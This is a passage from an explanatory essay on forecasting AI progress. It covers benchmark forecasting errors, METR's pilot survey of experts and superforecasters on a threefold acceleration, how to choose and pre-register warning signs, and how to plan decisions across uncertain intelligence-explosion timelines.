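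The worst errors were about AI's effects in the world, and they went in both directions. Specialists can be far off too. For software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, the Redwood Research forecaster expected horizons about 4 times as long as METR's, but they turned out to be around 20 times as long. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, horizons were a half to a third as long as METR's.

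### What a benchmark record can't settle

The recent misses are probably a good reason to move forecasts of benchmark scores earlier, and a fair reason to do the same for forecasts of an Automated Coder. They are a much weaker reason to expect an earlier intelligence explosion, because forecasters disagree less about scores than about what the scores lead to. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil of the company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. They can make similar benchmark forecasts because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poorer guide to AGI than Lifland does. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts would therefore not show which of them is right about AGI.

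The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation in the 2022 tournament between how accurate people were on short-term questions and what they believed about catastrophic risks by 2100. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The formula did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. An intelligence explosion would break the trend, and the formula's success in years without a break is little evidence about when one will come.

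The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, and this result carries over to AI timelines. Taking the median removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but not those that everyone shares, such as reading too much into the same report.

### METR's pilot survey

Asking forecasters what would change their minds avoids part of the problem. METR (2025) did this with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The survey defined a threefold acceleration as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it an 8 percent chance.

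Participants then made forecasts assuming various test results. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5 and 18 percent, nearly eliminating the disagreement. If AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, the forecasts hardly changed, because many participants already expected that result by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert participants thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters still doubted it.

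Superforecasters and experts disagreed far more about the consequences. Superforecasters gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, a probability below 0.5 percent, while experts gave each more than 18 percent. The gap did not close when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. The exact figures mean little because the pilot had only 18 participants, some of whom seem to have understood the questions differently. The pilot is more useful for finding out which evidence people would accept.

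### Choosing warning signs

A good warning sign is much more likely to appear if the event is close than if it is far away. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion within two years, and that some test result has a 60 percent chance of appearing soon if the explosion is that close and a 15 percent chance if it isn't. Seeing the result raises the forecast to 50 percent, while not seeing it lowers the forecast to about 11 percent. If the two chances are instead 95 and 90 percent, as they might be for a benchmark that AI is about to master anyway, seeing the result raises the forecast only to 21 percent.

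The forecaster should write down the sign to watch for, the deadline and the planned response before the result is known, because results are easy to explain away afterwards. Redwood Research wished that Anthropic had published intermediate predictions along with its forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, and worked out its own account of what progress the forecast would require along the way. With such predictions, someone who believed the forecast could have found out in 2026 that it was failing.

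Signs also arrive late. METR published its assessment only a week after its team left Anthropic, but most of the evidence described models and working habits from earlier in the year. If a Superhuman AI Researcher could follow a sign within months, work on a response that takes a year to prepare has to begin before the sign appears.

### Planning for more than one date

Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes that the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. He adds that companies or governments may slow development, which would delay those events regardless of what the technology allows.

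Different decisions depend on different parts of the distribution. Work that takes long to prepare and would be essential if self-improving AI arrived early, such as securing a company's models against theft, should be timed to the 10 percent date. In August the three AI Futures Project forecasters agreed on that date to within five months, so an official deciding whether to start such work didn't need to know which of them had the best median. Commitments that are hard to reverse, like spending all of an organisation's savings by 2028, depend on the late part of the distribution, where the same three forecasters were decades apart. An organisation can often split such a commitment by spending now on what an early arrival would require and making the rest conditional on a warning sign.
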